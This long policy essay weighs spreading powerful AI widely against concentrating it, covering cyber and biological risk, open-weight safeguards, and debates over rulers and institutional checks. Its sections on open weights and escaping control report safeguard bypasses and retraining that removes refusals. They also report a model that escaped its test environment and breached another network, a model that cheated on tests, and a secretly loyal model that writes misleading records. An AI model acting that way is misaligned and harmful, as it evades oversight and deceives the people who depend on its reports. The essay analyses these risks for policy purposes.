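Some people are more dangerous than others. Suppose that only ten of the ten million want to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a year. The average chance per person is still one in ten million, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. The uneven distribution therefore hardly changes the total risk, but it makes prevention easier, because stopping those ten people would remove all of it. If all ten can already download the capability, giving it to everyone else adds nothing to this danger.

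The risks are also correlated. If ten million people run copies of one model, a flaw in it could affect them all on the same day. For a given average risk per person, this correlation makes a catastrophe less likely in any given year, but much larger if it happens.

The formula also does not include safeguards and defences. If they stop a fraction *d* of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, *p* becomes *p* × (1 − *d*). Stopping 99 per cent of these attempts would cut the yearly risk from ten million holders to about 1 per cent. Stopping 99.99 per cent would cut it to 0.01 per cent, the same as for a thousand holders with no defences. The formula counts only what individual holders might do, so it leaves out the danger that a thousand people with exclusive control of AI would use it against everyone else.

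### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

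Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but some would, and they might destroy hundreds. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says this physical bottleneck makes controls on nuclear weapons at least somewhat enforceable, though at enormous cost.

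The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world moves far enough from its present condition. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

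A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, civilisation might last only a few years.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Neither was writing mainly about AI. Whether widely held AI would be a black ball depends on what it lets people do and how well others can protect themselves.

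### Computer security

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to carry out an attack with those needed to prevent or survive it. Software defenders benefit greatly from being able to copy a fix to every user for almost nothing. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and a fix protects only the people who have installed it.

AI became much better at attacking computers in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that these two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol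 never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't mean that any subscriber could break into a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

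Both models are closed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), as the strongest open-weight model in this field. If open-weight models stay 6-7 months behind, people could download a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can already exploit some software flaws in the time between the software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used it to produce working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser that they tried. Each attack cost about $1,000 of compute, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project. Similar spending on Google's Chrome browser was unsuccessful. They reported an unpublished flaw to Firefox's maker,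 which fixed it. They draw no conclusion about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

Defenders have used the same abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. That average of about nine per project suggests that defenders still had many left to find. Someone then has to repair each flaw, and everyone who uses the software has to install the repair.

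So many serious security flaws came to light in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but no sudden change in the level of danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by this, though nervously, and thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. He observes that the chaos had until then mostly been confined to organisations that run large digital products.

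This record is evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but it covers only a few months, and emergency responders were already strained. For now, computer security appears able to withstand the harm from spreading AI, provided that defenders keep getting the new abilities first.

### Biology

Defence is slower in biology than in software. A software company can send the same fix to a billion computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person. A disease can also spread without any further effort from the person who released it. But an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which don't come with a downloaded model.

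There is much less public evidence on how much AI helps in biology than in computer security. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* quotes OpenAI as writing in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In August that year, before releasing an open-weight model called gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how capable a malicious user could make it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how staff trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. These copies still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

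That was a sensible test, and its result was reassuring about gpt-oss, but less so about the far more capable open-weight models of late 2026. It also measured what a model can do on a set of tasks, and a person in a laboratory may fail for reasons those tasks don't cover. The chance of an AI-assisted pandemic could therefore be tiny or alarmingly high. Since one successful attack might kill millions, and defences take months or years to build, I think the case for caution is much stronger here than for computer attacks.

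### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, check what users ask and what the model answers, and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the training is the only one of these safeguards that remains. *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an essay on weapons of mass destruction, points out that companies cannot detect misuse of a model that runs on the user's own hardware.

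The training is also fairly easy to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a malicious user can train an open-weight model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Other users don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

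GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak to begin with. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they had a reason to look for faults. But the Firefox researchers, who work for neither company, met no refusals when they presented their work as a security exercise.

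Z.ai took some precautions. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there, describe a staged release in which chosen security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, other users then got access through the company's servers, and the weights were released last. This gave defenders some time, but it could not make the safeguards any stronger once the weights were public.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable protections, because a user can't restore knowledge that the model never had. In the studies they cite, such models resisted harmful retraining much better and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information, and researchers don't yet know exactly which material produces which ability. The method suits some dangers better than others. A model can do without detailed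 knowledge of a few dangerous viruses, but finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing software, so a model without that skill would be a poor programmer.

Excluding a model from one country's distribution scheme would achieve little if people there could download it from another country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the risks of open weights as an area of mutual interest between countries. It adds that few developers test how dangerous their models become after malicious retraining, though OpenAI did so for gpt-oss.

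### Systems that escape control

A badly aligned AI, meaning one that pursues something other than what people intended, can do harm even if its owner isn't malicious. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model found previously unknown flaws, got out of its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells security work, but the incident is a useful warning that a single model can cause a security breach during a single test.

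Widely available models misbehave too. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in some tests. If Ben told such a model to balance a customer's accounts, it might invent a receipt to do so. That would be bad for Ben and his customer, but other people could probably correct the error.

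Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse, though they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Their position is reasonable given what researchers have observed, but there are reasons to expect publishing the weights to matter more with more powerful systems. Even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safety training, so if ten million owners adapt a model to their own work, some versions will behave oddly. A company can fix a serious fault in a closed model for everyone at once or shut the model down, but if the weights are public, each owner has to choose to install the fix. Wide distribution might therefore be more likely to prolong a loss of control than to start one.

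### Races between armed rivals

Some technologies are dangerous because they give ordinary people a reason to attack. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's nuclear weapons by striking first. In reality, by the mid-1960s both could expect to retaliate after an attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. If the submarines had been easy to track, either side might have started a war for fear that the other would strike first.

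Rivals with powerful AI could face similar pressure if each thought that another's next model might disable its defences. They might also accept risks that they would refuse if they had no competitors. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition that only ten more years of study could resolve. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would get one first.

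Restraint becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose several developers promise to delay a dangerous model, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise. The chance that all of them keep it is about 90 per cent with two developers, 60 per cent with ten and 8 per cent with fifty.

Anna would not join this race by using an older model to check her benefits, but publishing the weights of a nearly leading model could help a government or company join it, because they could build on that model instead of starting from nothing. Spreading computers rather than the newest models might make a first strike less tempting, since ten million home computers are harder to destroy than a few data centres. That would help only if the computers ran different software, so that a single flaw could not disable them all.

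### Preparing before an ability spreads

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people can make widely held technology safer by making defence easier. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting a central authority in charge. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, and he expects easy attack to lead to a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

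Buterin's example is a fictional pandemic in 2042. Monitors detect the virus early, air filters slow its spread, and people wear masks when a pocket tester beeps. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and filters halve this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that cut the infections they cause by 70 per cent, the number falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.42), or 0.87. Each case now causes fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak dies out, although no single measure would have stopped it.

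The objection he found most compelling is that this would take decades, while superintelligence may be only a few years away. One of his two answers is legal liability. Owners of equipment that an AI takes over during an attack would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. Under capability sharing, those owners would include people like Ben, who could never pay for a catastrophe and would probably need insurance.

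If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only while three international bodies kept signing a weekly approval, and each approval would cover every chip or none. This partly addresses the worry about Dickens's shutdown system, since nobody could switch off other people's machines and keep their own running. Consumer hardware would be exempt, so Ben's computer would keep working during a shutdown while Anna's share of a data centre would stop.

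*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner, an AI policy researcher, replies that this can't work for long because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. If an ability costs $1 billion to produce today and the cost falls tenfold each year, it will cost $1 million in three years and $10,000 in five. Governments would have to watch more and more people to stop them from getting it.

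She proposes instead to use the time between when an ability first appears and when it spreads widely, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and help hospitals and power companies improve their security. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases somewhat or predicting dangerous abilities earlier.

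The buffer before GLM-5.3 lasted about five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to Fasano and colleagues' report. That was long enough for defenders to find thousands of flaws, but probably not for a hospital to replace its old computers. Toner accepts that her plan could fail if AI progresses very fast, and she does not offer it as an answer to AI systems that take over by themselves.

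In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine make defence the first part of their programme, under the heading "avert". They fear that after an AI catastrophe, or even a smaller accident, frightened governments would put the technology under central control. They therefore see protection against disaster as a condition of keeping AI widely held. Among other things, they want governments to fund:

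- wastewater monitoring, ultraviolet air cleaning, and DNA screening that can recognise unfamiliar threats
- AI tools that rewrite old software and prove mathematically that new software is secure
- research on aligning AI, and on limiting the harm that a badly aligned system can do

They draw on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which also calls for more work on adaptation alongside efforts to change what AI systems can do.

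Drago and Laine expect every measure to have holes, so they rely on using many at once. If four independent layers each stopped 90 per cent of attempts, together they would stop 99.99 per cent, enough to make ten million holders as safe as a thousand in the earlier example. Real layers are less independent, because a careful attacker looks for a route that avoids several of them. Drago and Laine make detailed suggestions for pandemics and software, but say little about drones and other cheap physical weapons beyond noting that protection against them may become important.

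### One technology without a defence

A critic of these plans argues that they fail if even one attacker succeeds. If AI made ten kinds of catastrophic weapon cheap, and society had a 90 per cent chance of finding an adequate defence against each, the chance of finding all ten defences would be only about 35 per cent. Defenders must also divide their money among all the threats, including ones nobody has thought of, while attackers can spend all of theirs on the weakest point.

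If AI made even one weapon of Bostrom's worst kind available to everyone, better browsers and cleaner air would not protect us. But nobody knows whether such a weapon exists, or whether AI could make it cheap if it also required rare materials or unusual skill. Restriction can also fail through a single gap, since a ban has to hold against every group for as long as the ability keeps getting cheaper. The critic wants a central authority to get the strongest AI first and stop everyone else from obtaining the dangerous parts, which would require citizens to trust that authority with a great deal of power.

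### What can be spread at low cost

Spreading an AI capability poses little security risk if one person can do only limited harm with it and others can repair the damage. It is dangerous if a single misuse could kill very large numbers of people before anyone could respond. The ratings below are my judgement from the evidence so far.

| Ability | What one holder might do with it | How well others can respond | Security cost of spreading it |
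|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, drafting, translation, legal help | Fraud or floods of messages | Fairly well, with identity checks and limits | Low |
| Planning, bargaining and following politics | Organise harmful groups more effectively | Usually, with the same tools | Low to moderate |
| Finding flaws in software | Help with theft or disruption | Well, if the fixes arrive first | Moderate, and lower after a delay |
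| Running whole attacks on networks | Disrupt many organisations at once | Unevenly, since old systems are hard to repair | High for now |
| Directing armed drones or robots | Kill people at a distance | Poorly so far | High |
| Automating AI research | Build systems with any of the other abilities | Nobody knows | High |
| Designing dangerous diseases | Start a pandemic | Slowly | Very high |

Most of what Anna needs to contest a decision, or Ben needs to earn a living, is near the top of the table. Unfortunately, a general-purpose model doesn't separate those capabilities from the ones lower down. A model that can write Ben's accounting software can probably also find flaws in someone else's, and he will be able to download it whether or not the government gives it to him.

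The rows are easier to separate in biology, where developers can leave the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data and suppliers can refuse suspicious orders. In computer security, a delay of several months lets defenders repair software before the ability spreads. A government could also give people chips without publishing any new weights, but owners could run any model they downloaded. The government could prevent that by keeping the chips in a data centre and checking what people ran on them. That would lower the security risk but also let the government cut Anna off.

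## Would concentrated control with generous sharing be safer?

If the strongest AI is too dangerous for everyone to hold, a few people could keep it and share what it produces with everyone else. Anna might then receive a far larger payment and excellent free medical care, while Ben would get only a model too weak to threaten the people in charge. Most people who write about AI and power see this as the outcome to avoid. Seth Herd, who wrote *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, thinks it may be the least bad option. He debates this with a pseudonymous critic, cousin_it, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* (2026). The two exchanged drafts privately for about a month before publishing and still disagreed.

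### A ruler with nothing to fear

Herd imagines one person in control of a superintelligence that reliably obeys and has no rival. He believes nearly everyone wishes other people more good than ill, and that people behave worst when they feel threatened. Past rulers had good reason to feel threatened, because a king who lost his throne might also lose his life and family. They also had advisers who were afraid to tell them the truth. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe and could get an honest answer to any question. Herd expects such a person to become kinder over the decades, and writes that secure power "probably purifies".

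Generosity would also cost such a ruler very little. Herd argues that much of history's cruelty was profitable. Russian nobles would have become poorer by freeing their serfs, and King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. A ruler whose machines did all the work would gain nothing by exploiting anyone. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces today, or roughly $14,000 a year for each person. Even a ruler who cared only slightly about other people could make them all comfortable.

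Finally, Herd argues that sharing AI widely would be unstable. Unlike a gun, an AI that can improve itself or invent weapons gives its owner more and more power. If many people had such an AI, the first to attack might win, which would favour the most vicious. Preventing this would require close surveillance of everyone's computers and workshops, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that sharing AI was supposed to prevent.

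He would be undecided between the two dangers if he were not also worried about misaligned AI. Each extra group racing to build a superintelligence might build one that nobody controls.

Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible person gaining control at 1 to 10 per cent, but stresses that he is very uncertain. This figure concerns the character of the people most likely to end up in charge, and excludes the chance that the AI disobeys them or that people fight a war over who gets it. He would prefer a slowdown or a pause to any of this. His argument doesn't apply to AI too weak to threaten humanity's existence.

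### A few altruists among the powerful

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes a related argument about a world in which a handful of politicians and executives control nearly all the AI. Even if most of them were selfish, a few generous ones could support everyone else with a small part of their wealth. The author accepts that inequality would be enormous but cares more about whether the people at the bottom live well.

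An obvious objection is that the selfish would outcompete the generous by spending nothing on other people. According to the essay, weapons that no one can defend against would protect the generous too. The United States is far stronger than North Korea but does not impose its will there, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Altruists could likewise threaten to retaliate if anyone attacked them or the people they supported.

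A reply to the essay objects that the powerful may want a little cruelty as well as a little generosity, since some of them enjoy dominating people. North Korea's government has weapons to protect it from foreigners, but its citizens have no protection from the government. The essay's author conceded that such a world would contain pockets of oppression as well as altruism.

A few altruists might not be enough. Suppose that ten people each control a tenth of the world, and that each independently has a 30 per cent chance of being generous and a 5 per cent chance of being cruel. The chance that at least one is generous is 97 per cent, but Anna has only a 30 per cent chance of living under someone generous. The chance that at least one is cruel is 40 per cent.

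She would do better if she could move, or if the altruists could protect people in other rulers' territory. In the discussion of *Sense making about extreme power concentration*, one participant imagined altruists setting up sanctuaries for everyone else. A critic asked why all the poor would end up there rather than under a less kind ruler. The argument therefore works only if the altruists control a good deal of territory or can make the other rulers let people leave.

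### Why sharing the benefits might not be enough

cousin_it expects the powerful to treat people worse as the gap in power grows. Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Even a ruler who wanted to help everyone might impose a religion or an ideology on them. A wise AI could advise against this, but cousin_it doubts that rulers would accept an AI that questioned their orders.

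cousin_it also doesn't accept that spreading AI would let small groups threaten the world, arguing that everyone else's defences would improve as well. This argument is stronger for software than for biology.

cousin_it also points to India, which had repeated famines under British rule and none on that scale after independence. The economist Amartya Sen gave a well-known explanation for this: a government that faces elections and a free press has strong reasons to prevent famine. If Sen is right, India is good evidence for spreading political power, but it tells us little about spreading weapons.

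In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that large organisations can use their size to pull further ahead of small ones. Their knowledge used to leak out as employees changed jobs and competitors took their products apart, but companies can now let people use a product without letting them inspect or change it. Generous sharing of AI's benefits would take this to an extreme, since Anna could receive every medicine the AI invented and be no closer to inventing one without it.

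Buterin therefore wants governments to make technology spread, for example by requiring companies to use common standards, as the European Union did with phone chargers. He hopes better defensive technology will reduce the need for a central protector, though this plan could fail if even one weapon has no defence against it.

### Has anyone ever been that secure?

Herd is right that past tyrants never had the security he describes, so their crimes don't refute his claim, but for the same reason his claim has no direct evidence. One reader compared his argument to saying "the real dictatorship has never been tried". Herd accepts that the support from psychology is indirect, and says what he knows about Russian serfdom comes entirely from asking AI models.

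Leopold is a useful case because he ruled two peoples at once. He faced a parliament and a press in Belgium, but hardly anyone could restrain him in the Congo. That fits cousin_it's view but doesn't rule out Herd's, because Leopold wanted the rubber and a ruler with superintelligence would not need it.

Choussat, who writes about how to limit dangerous AI, sees some evidence of restraint in today's technology companies. An executive or engineer at Google could ruin many customers' lives by revealing what the company knows about them, but this rarely happens. Norms may explain some of that restraint, but a Google engineer who revealed this information could also lose their job or go to prison, which are risks Herd's ruler would not face.

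Ideology is another reason to doubt that safety and wealth would make rulers kind. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines the ten deadliest cases of intentional mass killing since 1800 and finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight. One of the two exceptions is Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed. A ruler who believes some group deserves to suffer may still believe it after becoming rich and safe. But according to the essay, political and economic turmoil makes fanatical ideas more attractive, so a secure world might produce fewer fanatics.

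The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people that asked whether we should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14 per cent agreed, chose "forever" again when asked separately how long the punishment should last, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25 per cent gave all three answers.

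Agreeing with a survey question is easy, and many of these people might recoil from actually doing what they endorsed. But they need not be sadists to endorse it. Someone could wish most people well, and so count as basically good by Herd's definition, while wanting to torture 80 million others. Herd guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others, but that figure excludes anyone who is cruel only to people they consider evil.

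Herd also expects an honest adviser to help the ruler improve. He thinks a superintelligence would be unlikely to flatter anyone by accident, but accepts that a ruler might order it to. Another reader pointed out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that a ruler might worry about this too, but argued that the easiest way to win people's approval would be to treat them well.

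### The fight to become secure

A ruler would have to win a competition for power before their control was secure. Herd thinks that such competition has usually made people worse, and lists this among the main risks of his own proposal. The contest might therefore make the winner more ruthless and leave them in charge of a world that had just been through a conflict.

In an earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd expected the first group with AI that could improve itself to attempt a "pivotal act", a drastic step to stop others from getting such AI, even if this was risky. The group might, for example, disable another country's data centres. If that country had nuclear weapons, it might respond before it knew whether the attack had succeeded.

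A fair comparison has to include the risk from the struggle for a monopoly. Nobody has good estimates of the risks of either concentrating or spreading AI, but suppose the struggle has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and, if it doesn't, there is a 5 per cent chance that the winner is a monster. The total risk is then about 19 per cent. Concentrating power would still be safer if spreading the same AI had a 33 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, but not if the chance were 10 per cent.

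Altruists would also have to win the struggle for control. One participant in the discussion of sanctuaries thought they would have to use AI to overthrow the government before less scrupulous rivals took power. Another worried that this would exclude anyone too principled to stage a coup, so everyone else would have to rely for protection on people willing to stage one.

A faction that expects its enemies to gain permanent control might fight out of fear, however comfortable its members are. Some people hope that the rich will have little reason to fight once they have almost everything they want, but this may be true only of fights over money.

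Dominance might bring peace once somebody has won. In a discussion of the essay on fanaticism, a reply from the authors' side described 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no equal, as unusually peaceful. A critic pointed to the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism, in which the strong killed enormous numbers of weaker people. The American example is also less encouraging than it looks. The period included the Rwandan genocide. The United States became dominant because the Soviet Union collapsed, not because it attacked its rivals first, and its leaders still had to face voters.

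### If the ruler gets it wrong

A secure ruler would have centuries to notice mistakes, and Herd expects most such rulers to listen to criticism and change course. But he accepts that even a basically good ruler might make a terrible moral mistake, such as failing to recognise that some AI systems can suffer, and never correct it.

The critic who raised the Mongols argues that a kind ruler's values may change, so people need some way to influence the ruler afterwards. But the ability to influence a ruler who doesn't want to be influenced is a form of power. If Anna and her neighbours could force a ruler to correct an error, they would have kept some of the power that Herd's arrangement takes away. Otherwise, they could only hope that the ruler noticed the error.

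Governments might promise that concentrated control would be temporary, but Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that such promises tend to fail. Marxist-Leninist theory held that a temporary dictatorship would defeat the old order and then wither away, but Stalin used its powers to strengthen the state. They also cite Robert Higgs's book *Crisis and Leviathan*, which argues that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis.

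Leaders do sometimes give up power peacefully. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament extended its own term a year at a time during the war. When the election came, Winston Churchill's party lost and he left office. But Parliament could have refused another extension, and Churchill depended on soldiers and officials who expected him to obey the result. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence could ignore the legislature, the soldiers and the officials.

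The superintelligence itself might also be misaligned. Herd wants few groups to build one, to make this less likely. Drago and Laine reply that it would be harder for a rogue AI to take over if everyone else had capable AI too. They accept that this would not help much if the rogue AI improved itself extremely fast, so much of the disagreement is about how fast it would improve.

Spreading AI can be irreversible too, since nobody can recall published weights. But governments could spread today's models and still restrict later ones that were too dangerous, whereas a ruler with a monopoly might never give it up. This is a good reason to delay concentrating power. However, according to the essay about altruists, restrictions become more intrusive and less effective the longer governments wait, because training gets cheaper.

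### Between one ruler and eight billion

Herd would prefer a small group to a single ruler. If each person had a 5 per cent chance of being a monster, a committee of nine people chosen independently would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of having a majority of monsters. But the committee would have a 37 per cent chance of including at least one, so it would be much safer only if the other members could restrain that person.

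Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers a different benefit of having more people in charge. People with different values can make deals in which each side gives up what matters less to it, and they may think better by arguing with each other. But they may also fight or fail to coordinate. The essay puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 to 1 million, or between one in 820,000 and one in 8,200 people. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* also lists intense concentration of power among the obstacles to trade and compromise.

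That estimate leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness. It also assumes that the powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from the world. Ten thousand employees of one AI company would probably be more alike, so they would bring less of the benefit.

Herd and cousin_it would both rather build no superintelligence, or build one that acts on good values instead of obeying whoever owns it. They may also roughly agree about today's AI. Herd does not want to shut down open models, even a next generation capable of dangerous hacking and bioengineering. He thinks deciding when AI has become too dangerous to spread will be a judgement call made by the leaders of the AI race, most likely the American president at the time.

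## Is it enough to equip the institutions that check power?

The strongest AI systems could go to legislatures, courts, auditors, opposition parties and journalists, rather than to everyone or only to a few leaders. Several competing companies would supply them. Anna would get a safer or slightly older system. If the government unlawfully stopped her payment, she would rely on a judge or legislator whose AI was as good as the government's.

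### Who would get what

In its 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Forethought proposed sharing some capabilities more widely than others. Even withholding a dangerous capability from everyone is safe only if the safeguards are very strong, because an insider who got around them would be the only one to have it. Forethought therefore wants several independent parties to have such capabilities and monitor one another's use of them.

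If AI that is very good at strategy or persuasion is too disruptive to make public, Forethought would give it to the developer's board and many of its employees, auditors, legislators from several parties, trusted foreign governments, journalists and academics. They should get the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives. They would also need enough compute, since a committee with an hour of machine time a day could not effectively check a president's office with a data centre.

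Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve any order to a large group of autonomous weapons, and possibly allowing a court to veto unlawful orders.

### Watching a government that runs on AI

Legislators and judges also need to see what the government does with its own AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains that they often can't, because much military and intelligence work is secret. Government contracts also often forbid AI suppliers to keep any data, so the suppliers can't check for abuse either. In the United States, the rules for autonomous weapons rest on a Defense Department directive that the department could withdraw at any time.

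Forethought's proposals for the United States include:

- logging all government use of AI and treating the logs as federal records
- software that reports suspicious AI behaviour to a congressional committee or a special court
- more staff and expertise for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine AI in national security
- legal protection for whistleblowers in secret agencies who go to Congress
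- training, technical staff and custom AI tools for legislators and judges

An automated government could be easier to audit than a human one, because AI systems leave written records that other AI systems can search. But a secretly loyal model might write misleading records, so auditors would also have to examine the model itself.

Supporters could add such rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress passes every year. Forethought accepts that some rules would slow the government's adoption of AI and could weaken it against foreign rivals, so it prefers rules that only slightly reduce the government's capabilities.

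### A committee, a court and a president

Suppose a president's benefits agency uses AI to stop payments to 400,000 people, including Anna, for suspected fraud. The opposition thinks the agency has hidden 200 journalists and organisers among them. A legislative committee obtains the files. Ten staff reading 50 files a day each would need 800 working days to read them all. They could read a random sample of 1,000 in two days, but it would probably contain none of the 200.

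An AI could read every file. If each contained 5,000 tokens, this would cost about $50,000 at the input price for Claude Mythos Preview listed on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page. The committee could look for cases where the stated reason didn't match the evidence, and check whether those cases involved critics of the president unusually often. A second model from another company could repeat the search in case the first was biased.

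The committee could then publish its findings, question officials under oath and threaten the agency's budget. A court could use its own AI to test the agency's explanation, then order the agency to resume the payments. Anna could do none of this with Ben's computer, however good its model, because she has no legal power to demand the files.

Courts and legislatures can check a president only if the people who enforce orders obey them. South Korea's president declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some legislators climbed fences to get in, and 190 of the 300 voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. Forethought notes that various commanders refused orders during the crisis. Better AI might have helped the legislators organise, but it would not have got them past robots that obeyed only the president.

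Forethought therefore supports work on training government AI to follow the law rather than just instructions. But someone has to interpret the law, and if government AI always deferred to a supreme court, the judges could stage a coup. Today, soldiers would probably ignore a court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but an AI trained to accept the court's rulings might not. Forethought has no complete answer, but recommends testing the rules beforehand against a very large number of strange cases.

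### Project Glasswing

Companies and governments gave selected groups early access to powerful AI several times in 2026, mainly to secure computer systems rather than to help check those in power.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos (Nolan, 2026). The company feared that large cyberattacks would become more common if anyone could use the model. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the scheme, called Project Glasswing. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

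Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. The partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools.

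The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, on 9 June, nine weeks after the preview began. When users asked about certain cybersecurity or biology topics, an older model answered instead. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, remained restricted to partners.

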